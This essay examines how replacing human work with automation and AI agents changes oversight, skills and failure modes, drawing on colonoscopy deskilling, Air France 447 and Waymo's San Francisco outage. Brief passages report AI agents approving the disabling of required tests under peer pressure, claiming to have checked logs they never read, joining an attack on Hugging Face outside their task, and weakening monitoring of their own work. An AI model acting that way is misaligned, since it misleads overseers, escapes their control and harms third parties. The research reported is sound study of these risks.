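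Some models were less careful when several teammates backed a request or when they had many teammates' work to check. When one teammate asked to switch off a required software test, Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs. When other teammates backed the request, it approved in 43% to 48%. With 15 neutral teammates instead of 15 supporters, it approved in 8%, so the increase came from the teammates' agreement rather than the size of the group. Three of the other leading models never approved. With 16 teammates, the two Claude models read only some of the logs, missed a deletion and still made a claim about every log in 74% of runs, compared with none when they had four teammates or fewer. GPT-6 Astra read all 16 logs every time, which suggests that developers can fix this problem.

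Cooperation between agents can cause harm. Wu and colleagues write that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, even though they had recognised that it was outside their task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, partly attributed this to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

### When several agents beat one

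Wu and colleagues also summarise earlier research on why teams of agents fail. In their taxonomy, Cemri and colleagues trace many failures to unclear instructions, agents working at cross purposes and weak checking of results. Other studies found that a team can hold back its best member, and that more capable models gain less from working with others. If one agent can already do the whole job, adding others mostly increases the amount of text it has to process.

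A team helps most when the job splits into parts that hardly affect one another. Suppose that a job would take one agent W hours, that n agents share it equally, and that each must spend c hours keeping up with each of the others. The job then takes

W/n + c(n − 1) hours.

If W is 60 hours and c is half an hour, four agents finish in 16.5 hours. Eleven agents are the fastest, at about 10.5 hours, and 30 take as long as four. If the parts were completely separate, c would be zero and 30 agents would finish in two hours. The example uses invented numbers and leaves out mistakes, but it shows why the same team can be very fast at one job and slower than a small group at another.

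Replacing people with agents probably lowers c, because agents read and write quickly and don't need meetings, but it doesn't make the parts of the job independent. Many instances of Claude could work in parallel on the translation of Bun partly because the program was already divided into files and had its own tests. They still interfered with one another, and Jarred Sumner had to step in. Without him, one of the agents would have had to notice a problem that nobody had been assigned, and even the leading models failed about a quarter of the time in Wu and colleagues' tests of initiative.

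## What work is left for people after a substitution?

When instances of Claude disrupted one another's work on Bun, Jarred Sumner could tell what was going wrong, partly because he had created the program. A future supervisor may never have written a large program by hand. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants, where engineers had automated normal running and left operators to deal with whatever went wrong. A more advanced control system could depend more on its operator, which Bainbridge called ironic because designers expected the opposite.

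### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge describes designers who see operators as unreliable and want to remove them. But designers' own mistakes can cause much of the trouble in a plant. Designers also leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate, so the operator may end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support in doing them.

Most of these tasks involve either watching the machine or taking over when it fails. To take over well, an operator needs three things that automation tends to remove:

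- *Practised control.* An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert may take over as a beginner. It is then hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction.
- *Knowledge of the plant.* People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and they recall best what they use often. The operators of 1983 had mostly run their plants by hand before automation. Bainbridge noted a concern that later generations would lack this experience.
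- *A current picture.* Before taking over from a colleague, manual operators might spend 15 to 30 minutes in the control room getting a feel for the process. An operator who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds has no time for this.

A machine usually hands over control because something is wrong, so the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

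Even an alert operator may be unable to check a computer's decisions. The computer can decide faster than a person and consider more factors, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator's judgement is a poor way to check it.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. Neither prepares them fully, since nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Frequent alarms at least give operators regular practice. The most successful automation rarely needs intervention, so it may require the most spending on training.

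The paper explains why these problems should arise but gives almost no figures on how quickly skills fade or how much attention drops. Later research has measured some of these effects.

### Attention in partly automated cars

A partly automated car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared this with driving by hand. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means more with the automation on:

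| Measure | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side tasks, such as using a phone | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side tasks, simulators only | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Side tasks, real roads only | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

The evidence that drivers look away from the road more is fairly strong. Some of the extra glances went to the instrument panel, which someone supervising the car has reason to check, but glances elsewhere off the road also increased. The result for side tasks depends heavily on three groups of drivers in simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that studies without a clear effect on side tasks or workload were less likely to be published.

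More surprisingly, supervising the car seems on average to be about as demanding as driving it, even though the driver no longer steers. Reaction tests suggested a little more workload with the automation on, while drivers' own ratings suggested less, though not significantly. These measures don't show how often drivers who had looked away then failed to respond to a hazard.

### Why people stop checking

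People also check a machine less carefully when it is usually right, and this can be a sensible use of their time. Suppose that a machine makes an error in a share p of cases. A check takes c minutes and catches a share h of the errors, each of which would otherwise cost L minutes to fix later. Checking saves time on average only if

p · h · L > c.

If checking a machine's output takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error wastes 200 minutes, checking saves time when the machine is wrong in more than about 3% of cases. Checking is therefore worthwhile with a machine that errs in 5% of cases, and it leaves errors in 1% of cases. If the machine's error rate then falls to 1% but the reviewer starts skimming and catches only 20% of errors, errors remain in 0.8% of cases. The machine's error rate has fallen by four-fifths, but the final error rate has fallen by only a fifth.

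Skimming is a reasonable choice for the reviewer if every error wastes 200 minutes, but a bad one if a few errors do far more harm or if someone else suffers the consequences. Checking everything can also fail. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

### Do doctors lose skill?

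The most prominent evidence on skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It was on for some days and off for others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after:

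| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

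The study had no comparison centres that worked without AI over the same months, so it can't show that the software caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, performing 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Doctors who were busier, or who saw different patients, might have found fewer adenomas even if their skills hadn't changed. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been partly due to chance.

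The last row of the table has more than one possible explanation. Trials usually find that AI raises detection, but here the rate with the software on was no higher than before it was introduced. Busier clinics would explain this, because they would lower detection on days with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials made AI look better than it was, because doctors in those trials had also become worse at working without it.

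Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have been searching less hard rather than losing skill. The study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed, so the growths the doctors missed may mostly have been less serious ones.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in this study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested for the effect with a different design in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of detection software. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of colonoscopies before they had the software, 31.5% while they used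 it and 30.0% after they stopped. Neither beginners nor experienced doctors were significantly worse after using the software than before. Beginners found more polyps while using it but did not keep a significant gain afterwards.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any harm may be temporary. That is reassuring for a hospital that gives up its software for good, but less so for one whose software fails one morning, because its doctors are then in much the same position as the Polish ones. The Norwegian trial included only six experienced doctors and did not count smaller polyps, so it could have missed a modest loss.

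Doctors may also use the attention they save for something else. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study. For example, a doctor might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel lining. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. In reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses, and they call for rigorous trials.

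A few months is also a short time to lose a skill. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### What happens to the time saved

According to the law of stretched systems, an organisation will tend to use the time a machine saves for more or faster work until people are as busy as before, although it could use that time for practice and careful checking. In *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, Woods treats this as a general law of how complex systems adapt, and warns that such adaptations can make later performance brittle if nobody manages them.

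A model in *Queue & AI* (2026) helps to show how this happens. Suppose that λ tasks arrive each day, that people have C hours of attention to give them, and that a task needs τ(H) hours of attention when people do it by hand and τ(A) hours when AI does it and people check and correct the result. If a share x of tasks goes through the AI, people can keep up only if

λ · [x · τ(A) + (1 − x) · τ(H)] < C.

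In an invented example, a team has 40 hours of attention a day and receives 50 tasks that take an hour each, so its backlog grows. A task done with AI takes only 36 minutes of attention. The team can keep up once it uses AI for more than half the tasks, and if it uses AI for all of them, it has 10 hours a day to spare. If its manager then accepts 70 tasks a day, the team needs 42 hours a day and falls behind again.

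The formula doesn't include the AI's speed. A draft produced in seconds saves no time if checking it takes as long as a person would take to write it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to draft an argument but still has to verify the citations. The hours must also include any work that the AI's mistakes create in other departments, or the organisation may only have moved the work.

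### Software engineers as reviewers

Software engineering is a good test of the law because its output has grown so quickly. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's October securities filing. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. In the third quarter, the company added over 45 times as much code per engineer each day as in 2024.

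Engineers can't read that much code as closely as they used to. If they spent a fifth of their time on review in 2024 and all of it now, they would have five times as long to read 45 times as much code, or about a ninth as long for each line. Tests and other models would then have to do most of the checking, as they did when Sumner translated Bun.

This fits the law because Anthropic used the gain to produce far more code rather than the same amount in less time. But the figures don't show whether its engineers work longer hours or feel more rushed, and the amount of code is a poor measure of useful work. A fast-growing AI company is also where one would most expect a gain to increase output. A company that kept its output steady and shortened the working week would be evidence against the law.

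*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that managers in several industries demand more output after a gain in productivity, often with fewer engineers. It also cites Keynes's 1930 prediction that people would work 15 hours a week within a century. That is about 780 hours a year, but in 2024 average hours per worker ranged from about 1,330 to more than 2,200 across the countries the OECD covers. Working hours in most rich countries have still fallen since 1930, so people have taken some of the gain as free time, and the demand for more output looks like a strong tendency rather than a rule without exceptions.

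Reviewing code also takes skills that engineers have so far learned mainly by writing it. Scientific American describes a randomised trial in which Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to do a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors, which is much of a reviewer's job. A quiz after one task can't show the effect of years of such work, but the result supports Bainbridge's concern that later generations will have to supervise without the experience of doing the work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) adds that the immediate savings can hide this kind of loss while an organisation still depends on the skills.

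### Keeping people able to oversee AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's ironies to AI agents. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent chooses its own steps, and some of them may be costly or impossible to undo. Nobody can test every possible sequence in advance, so someone has to oversee the agent while it works.
2. The overseer receives more plans, actions and explanations than a person can follow, along with repeated requests for approval. After a while, people approve without paying attention.
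3. Working this way gives people less practice in the skills they need to catch mistakes.
4. Developers may use people's approvals to train later models. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, the training rewards sounding confident.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The second step has some direct support, since experienced developers have been found to assume that a coding agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes the tests. The evidence for the third step is more mixed than the quoted conclusion suggests, as the two colonoscopy studies show. The fourth step is a plausible risk, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it a potential feedback loop.

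They propose six groups of remedies:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The overseer records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent acts freely within set limits and submits related changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation plants known errors to see whether the overseer catches them |
| Training and exercises | People regularly do the underlying task without AI |
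| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts |
| Role design | The overseer gains nothing from approving, and the employer rewards careful review |

These remedies come mostly from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test the whole set on people overseeing agents. Some also have drawbacks. Users may dislike a system that makes them stop and think, and an employer could use the monitoring data to judge staff. Bainbridge warned that making a machine fail more often to keep operators alert would destroy their trust in it. An organisation that plants errors should probably tell overseers afterwards which ones it planted.

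Breaks and practice also take time, which a stretched organisation will be tempted to cut. Better decision design may therefore last longer than the other remedies, because it reduces the number of approvals rather than requiring people to pay more attention to each one.

### What if the machine hardly ever fails?

If a machine is reliable enough, it doesn't matter that people have stopped watching it or forgotten how to do its job. Few programmers can read the machine code a compiler produces from their programs, and this rarely causes trouble because compilers rarely make mistakes.

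How reliable is reliable enough depends on what a failure costs. Suppose that a machine makes N decisions a year and fails in a share p of them. Each failure does harm L. A person with up-to-date skills would prevent a share s of that harm, and keeping such people ready costs K a year. Dropping the human check is cheaper if

p < K / (N · s · L).

With a million decisions a year, a cost of $2 million for the human check and people who prevent half the harm, the thresholds would be:

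| Harm per failure | The check costs more than it saves if the machine fails less often than |
|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 25 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| $1 million | 1 in 250,000 |

The figures are invented, but they show that the reply is much easier to defend for small, reversible errors. It is also hard to know whether a machine meets the threshold for the most harmful failures. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 250,000, an organisation would need about 750,000 independent trials with no failures, in conditions like those the machine will face in use.

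The calculation also assumes that failures happen separately and that the organisation can cope with each one. If thousands of copies of a model share a flaw, they may all fail in the same week, when few people remember how to do the work. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said of the Polish study that some might argue lost skill doesn't matter if AI finds more cancers, while others might argue that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervises it. Doctors with AI found more adenomas than doctors without it in the same months, but not more than doctors found before the software arrived, so the Polish figures don't settle the first argument.

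The case for human oversight is weak if overseers are inattentive and out of practice, because they then prevent almost no harm, and paying them is a waste however often the machine fails. The machine's failures still cause harm, so the organisation needs a safeguard that works.

Bainbridge recommends that a failing process shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap. If operators have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can shut it down themselves. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says they should not build the process.

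Mitchell and colleagues argue that expecting better AI to make oversight obsolete relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They also argue that flexible systems will always fail sometimes because their users want different and conflicting things. Better models could weaken the first objection, but the second would apply even to an agent that never made a technical mistake. Someone would still have to decide whose wishes the agent should follow, and notice when it had built something that worked but was not what people wanted.

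## How does substitution change the way a system fails?

A system can fail without any part of it breaking, as when an agent builds something that works but isn't what people wanted. Pilots met this kind of failure as autopilots became more capable. Woods and Sarter heard questions from them such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" The autopilot was often doing exactly what its settings required, but the crew was mistaken about those settings.

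### Surprises and abrupt handovers

An automation surprise begins when a pilot enters a wrong value, or when the automation changes mode by itself because of its internal logic or outside conditions. The crew then have the wrong idea of what the aircraft will do. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover this from the aircraft's odd behavior, such as flying past the point where it should have begun its descent, rather than from the displays. By then they may have little time to recover.

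Surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

- The automation acts without an instruction from a person immediately beforehand.
- Its users have gaps in their knowledge of how it behaves in different situations.
- It gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

One of these conditions alone may do little harm. A thermostat switches the heating on without an instruction, but it rarely surprises anyone because it follows one simple rule.

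Some surprises start with a mode error, in which a person does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Suppose a dial sets the angle of descent in one mode and the rate of descent in another. A pilot enters 33, meaning 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot is in the other mode and descends at 3,300 feet a minute. At a typical landing speed, that is about four times as fast as the pilot intended. The error requires both a pilot who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which the same entry has two meanings. Woods and Sarter say telling pilots to watch the mode display more closely generally doesn't work. They recommend fewer modes, and displays that make mode changes obvious and show what the aircraft will do next.

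A pilot flying by hand would notice ice building up on one wing gradually, because keeping the wings level would take more and more correction. If an autopilot silently makes those corrections, the handover is abrupt. Suppose the autopilot can move a control surface by at most 10 degrees and already needs 9 degrees to keep the wings level. When the ice requires 11 degrees, the autopilot disconnects, and the pilot has to supply all 11 at once without having felt the problem develop. Woods and Sarter call this a "bumpy transfer of control".

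### How a minor event becomes an accident

Few of these surprises end in a crash. Those that do often start with a problem that looks minor and could have been fixed. The crew misread the situation, the automation responds to what they enter, and each step makes the next one harder. Woods and Sarter call this a "going sour" accident, a pattern that researchers first described in operating rooms. Accident investigators use the term "controlled flight into terrain" for crashes in which a crew fly an aircraft into the ground without having lost control of it. Woods and Sarter think "managed flight into terrain" would describe some of these better, because the automation was flying and the crew were supervising it.

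Such accidents look baffling afterwards because the information that would have prevented them was usually available in the cockpit. They are rare because several things have to go wrong together and skilled people usually interrupt the sequence. In 1998, Woods and Sarter were concerned that these accidents made up a significant share of aviation's remaining risk, but said that only future data could show whether the share was growing.

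Recovery is difficult because, when something goes wrong, people have to watch more things, find out more and talk to one another more, and any effort the machine requires tends to rise at the same time. Woods and Sarter call this the escalation principle. For example, flying might take 50% of a crew's attention on a quiet day, and programming the flight computer another 10%. In bad weather, with a late change of runway, the figures might be 80% and 40%, which is more attention than the crew have. Researchers who studied only ordinary flights would conclude that the computer added little work.

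### Air France 447

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigators, reconstructs what happened in the cockpit almost second by second. The Airbus A330 was flying at 35,000 feet, at night and in slight turbulence. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two copilots at the controls.

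| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The measured airspeeds disagree, probably because ice crystals have blocked the probes. The autopilot disconnects, and the flight controls switch to a mode without protection against stalling. |
| 11 seconds | The second copilot says that they have lost the speeds. The pilot flying is pulling the nose up, and the aircraft climbs. |
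| 31 seconds | The airspeed on the left display is correct again. The aircraft has slowed by about 50 knots. |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is already falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board. |

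A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. None of the three pilots identified the stall. The airspeed fault that started the sequence lasted about a minute at most. In a simulation of about the first 50 seconds without pilot input, the aircraft rolled slowly to one side but its altitude changed little.

All three conditions for a surprise were present. The autopilot disconnected and the control mode changed without a command. The copilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude, or handling unreliable airspeed there, so they lacked these skills before automation could have eroded them. The feedback was also poor. The flight computers detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent but displayed no message about it. Instead, the pilots saw a changing list of consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. One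 message included a maximum speed but no minimum, and BEA thinks this could have led the pilots to believe that the main danger was flying too fast.

The stall warning became misleading. It depended on the angle at which the air met the wing, and the computers rejected that measurement whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the measurement became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped.

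The demands on the crew also rose, as the escalation principle predicts. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The second copilot was trying to read the messages, call the captain and monitor the flight path at the same time. Neither pilot could easily see how the other was moving the sidestick, so poor observability affected their work with each other as well as with the machine. The second copilot asked several times for a descent, saw the nose come down a little and went back to looking for the fault.

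The accident doesn't fit Woods and Sarter's account in one respect. The aircraft was flying steadily when the autopilot disconnected, and the autopilot had not been masking a growing problem. The handover was abrupt because the pilots suddenly lost information and protection, although the aircraft needed only small corrections.

BEA compared the flight with 13 earlier cases in which Airbus A330s and A340s had lost reliable airspeed while cruising. The autopilot had disconnected every time, and every aircraft had stayed within its safe limits. But BEA found no sign in the records that any crew had carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four crews had not identified the problem. The aircraft's safety case assumed that crews would recognise the fault quickly and use the procedure if necessary. Because the earlier flights had ended safely, the airline, the manufacturer and the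 regulators concentrated on the probes and didn't discover that crews weren't using the procedure. Air France fitted the new type of probe to the first of its aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

Flight 447's automation stopped when it received bad data and left the crew to fly the plane. Automation can be just as dangerous when it keeps acting on bad data. On two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Both aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manual before the first crash, so that crew had to counter a system they had probably never heard of.

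### When every copy fails at once

The A330 had three separate sources of airspeed data, so that the failure of one would not matter. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion flights. But the probes on Flight 447 went through the same cloud, and all three sources failed within seconds of one another.

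Copies of the same software can also fail together. Suppose that 1,000 human drivers come to an unusual junction, and that each has a 1% chance of misreading it. If their errors are independent, about 10 will misread it, and the chance that more than 20 do is less than 1 in 500. Now suppose that 1,000 cars run identical software, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes it misread this junction. There is then a 99% chance that no car misreads it and a 1% chance that they all do.

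The average is 10 errors in both cases. What changes is the spread around the average. For N drivers who each err with probability p, and whose errors have a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

√( N · p(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ] ).

| Correlation between two drivers' errors | Average number of errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
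| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

Even a correlation ρ of 0.01, too small to notice by comparing two cars, triples the spread in a fleet of 1,000. Testing one car for longer improves the estimate of p but gives no information about ρ.

The spread matters most when help is limited. Suppose a control centre can assist 30 drivers at once. With independent errors, more than 30 drivers almost never need help at the same time. With the shared flaw, 970 cars are left without help one time in a hundred, which averages 9.7 stranded cars per event. Two fleets with the same error rate can therefore strand very different numbers of cars on average, as well as in the worst case.

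Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025) reports in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that cars stopped mid-ride across the city. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and suspended the service.

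Asking a person had been a sensible precaution when the fleet was small, but it failed when every car in a larger fleet needed help at the same time. In an invented example, each of 500 cars needs a one-minute answer every 200 minutes, which keeps two or three advisers busy at any time. If a power cut makes each car ask every 10 minutes, the company needs 50 advisers. A centre with 10 could handle an ordinary day but would fall 40 requests behind in the first minute of the outage.

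The power cut may also have weakened the system by knocking out mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports the network failure and warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo blames the backlog in its account and doesn't mention the networks, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others. Human drivers can wave one another through a jam, but clearing the robotaxis might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote advisers deal with each car separately.

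Shared software also lets a company correct every copy at once. After the outage, Waymo began sending its whole fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. A thousand human drivers would each have had to learn this separately. But an update can also introduce a new flaw in every copy on the same day.

A shared flaw may also force a company to restrict cars that have not malfunctioned. If a driverless car goes through a barrier, every car with the same software might have the same flaw, whereas the authorities can respond to a human driver's mistake by suspending only that driver.

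Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that record is weak evidence about rare failures shared across a fleet. A fleet with a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere at once would still go ten years without such a failure about 90% of the time.

Safeguards can fail together with the machine they guard. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work. A monitor that rarely misses a mistake in tests gives little protection if the agent can disable it during the tasks where the agent goes wrong.

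### Who gets the blame

After an accident, people tend to look first at whoever was closest to the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the operator takes the blame, even though they may have had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who built it.

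One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. It later emerged that managers had ignored repeated problems with the filters that started the sequence, and that workers had been ordered to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

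In a more recent example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. The safety driver was there to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, a job that people do badly over long periods. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

Elish also counts the crew of Flight 447 among those who took the blame for a wider failure. The case is less clear than Three Mile Island, because the pilots' own inputs put a flyable aircraft into a stall. One rough way to divide the responsibility is to compare the pilots with other competent crews in the same position. No crew in the 13 earlier cases appears to have used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and crews who heard a stall warning often thought it made no sense. These failures reflect training, procedures and displays more than two particular pilots. Holding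 the nose up until the aircraft stalled was much more unusual. But BEA reports that another A330 crew made similarly violent inputs in 2003 after their probes iced up, though they pushed the nose down when the warning sounded.

Who gets blamed for an accident affects what gets fixed. If an airline responds by replacing the pilot, the next one will use the same displays. BEA, whose investigations aren't meant to assign blame, made 41 recommendations on matters including training, simulators, cockpit displays and the supervision of airlines. Woods and Sarter say that blaming the designer instead would be little better, because accidents of this kind have several causes, none of which would have been enough alone.

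They also object to the common use of accident statistics as a reason to remove the human. Analyses at the time found that human performance contributed to 70% or 75% of aviation accidents, but that figure leaves out the accidents that people prevented. It would not include the 13 flights on which crews lost their airspeed and landed safely.

### Accident rates by generation of airliner

The same bias works against automation. Nobody writes a 200-page report on a flight where the computers stopped a pilot from stalling the aircraft, so a collection of accident reports makes both people and machines look worse than they are. Rates per flight avoid this problem. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) gives them for four generations of Western-built jets, averaged over ten years:

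| Generation and first year | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights | Last year of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| 2, from 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4, from 1988 | Electronic flight controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 | 2025 |

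The most automated airliners, the fourth generation, have the lowest accident rate, which is evidence against inferring from Flight 447 and the 737 MAX that automation has made flying more dangerous overall. The fourth generation includes the A330, and its rate counts accidents in which the protections switched off automatically.

The figures don't show how much of the fall automation caused. The averages for the first two generations end decades before the others, and air travel improved in many ways in between. Airbus also credits regulation, training and a stronger safety culture. The third and fourth generations are easier to compare because both averages end in 2025, but different airlines may fly them on different routes. Many older jets now carry cargo. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved third-generation aircraft, and two were freighters. One freighter ran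 off the runway and killed two people in a ground vehicle. The third accident was a collision with a military helicopter. It is hard to say whether newer flight controls would have prevented either of these two accidents.

Some choices about what to count also make the fourth generation look safer. Airbus, whose aircraft made 79% of that generation's flights in 2025, puts the 737 MAX in the third because of its basic design. It also leaves out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Reversing these choices would narrow the gap between the generations but not close it. Even if each generation had made only 100 million flights in the ten years, adding the 787 crash and the two MAX crashes to the fourth would raise its rate from 0.04 to 0.07, and removing the MAX crashes from the third would lower its rate from 0.14 to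 0.12.

Rates for particular kinds of accident are more informative, because each technology was supposed to prevent a particular kind. Accidents in which the crew lost control in flight were 91% rarer in fourth-generation aircraft than in third-generation ones, as one would expect if the new flight controls worked. Accidents in which the crew flew into the ground while still in control were 87% rarer in third-generation aircraft than in second-generation ones, which had no terrain warnings when new. These percentages cover each generation's whole history, so some of the difference still reflects the decades in which the aircraft flew.

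Automation can also reduce the total number of failures while introducing a new kind. Suppose an older aircraft has 100 fatal accidents per 100 million flights, all from causes that crews know well. A more automated aircraft has 10 of those accidents, plus 5 in which the crew misunderstood the automation. The total has fallen by 85%, but a third of the remaining accidents are of a kind the older aircraft never had. The newer aircraft is still the better choice, but an airline that buys it also needs to train its pilots for the new kind of accident.

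## How can the effects of a substitution be worked out in advance?

An airline can train its pilots for a new kind of accident only if someone has predicted it. Accident counts come too late for this. The newest generation of airliners has about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, so an airline would need about 75 million flights without a fatal accident to be 95% confident that a new way of flying was no worse. Designers therefore have to predict most side effects by analysing the work and running trials.

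One proposal researchers have analysed in this way is to fly airliners with a single pilot at the controls. In one version, two pilots are on board, but during the cruise one sleeps for up to two and a half hours while the other flies alone. This would reduce the number of extra pilots that long-haul flights now carry so that the crew can rest in turn. In the other version, the only pilot in the cockpit flies from take-off to landing.

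### What the second pilot does

Some of the second pilot's work is task work, such as talking to air traffic control or carrying out a checklist. The rest is mostly teamwork:

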